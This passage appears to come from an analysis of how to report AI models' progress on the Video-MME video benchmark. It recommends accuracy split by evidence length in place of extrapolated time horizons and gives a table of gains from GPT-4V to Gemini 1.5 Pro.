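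METR suggests reporting the percentage score for benchmarks like Video-MME. A single percentage hides any weakness on long videos, so it is better to report accuracy separately for questions with short, medium and long evidence. Nguyen and Fithian similarly recommend, for software, plotting models' success rates at fixed human completion times, such as 15 minutes or one hour, against their release dates. The chart still depends on a fitted curve, but readers can see whether models improved on long tasks without converting the improvement into a horizon.

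For Video-MME, the improvement from GPT-4V to Gemini 1.5 Pro would look like this.

| Length split | Median evidence length | Gain without subtitles | Gain with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 26 s | 11.2 points | 11.3 points |
| Medium | 2.7 min | 18.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Long | 14.8 min | 13.9 points | 20.5 points |

Subtitles raise the gain on long videos from 14 points to 21, a modest change compared with the horizon's increase from 17 times to 960 times. The sampling error on each gain is at most about 4.5 points either way. The evidence lengths are less certain, because Fu and colleagues marked the evidence for only a sample of the videos. A proper version of this table would group every question by its own evidence length and give the number of questions in each group.

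Estimates are safer when they stay within the tested range, and using evidence length instead of video length doesn't make extrapolating beyond it any safer. With median evidence length on the horizontal axis, the four Gemini horizons range from 43 minutes of evidence to about 172,000 minutes.

Accuracy by evidence length leaves out the time people spend searching, and scores for different benchmarks aren't comparable if the questions differ in difficulty or number of options. It also can't show whether models are better at video than at software, which was the reason for putting video on the chart. For domains where longer tasks are not harder, METR suggests that speed or the gain in people's productivity may be more relevant. Researchers could measure the productivity gain for video by timing people on the same questions with and without a model's help.

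Researchers who still want a horizon can report a lower limit. METR does this in effect when it reports that models answer questions about hour-long videos with success rates above 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's horizon is longer than the long split's average of 41 minutes even without subtitles, because its score of 67.4% exceeds the threshold of 62.5%, which allows for guesses, by more than the sampling error of about three points. Questions of the same kind about two-hour videos could test the 116-minute estimate directly. Testing the estimate for the model with subtitles would require videos more than a week long.
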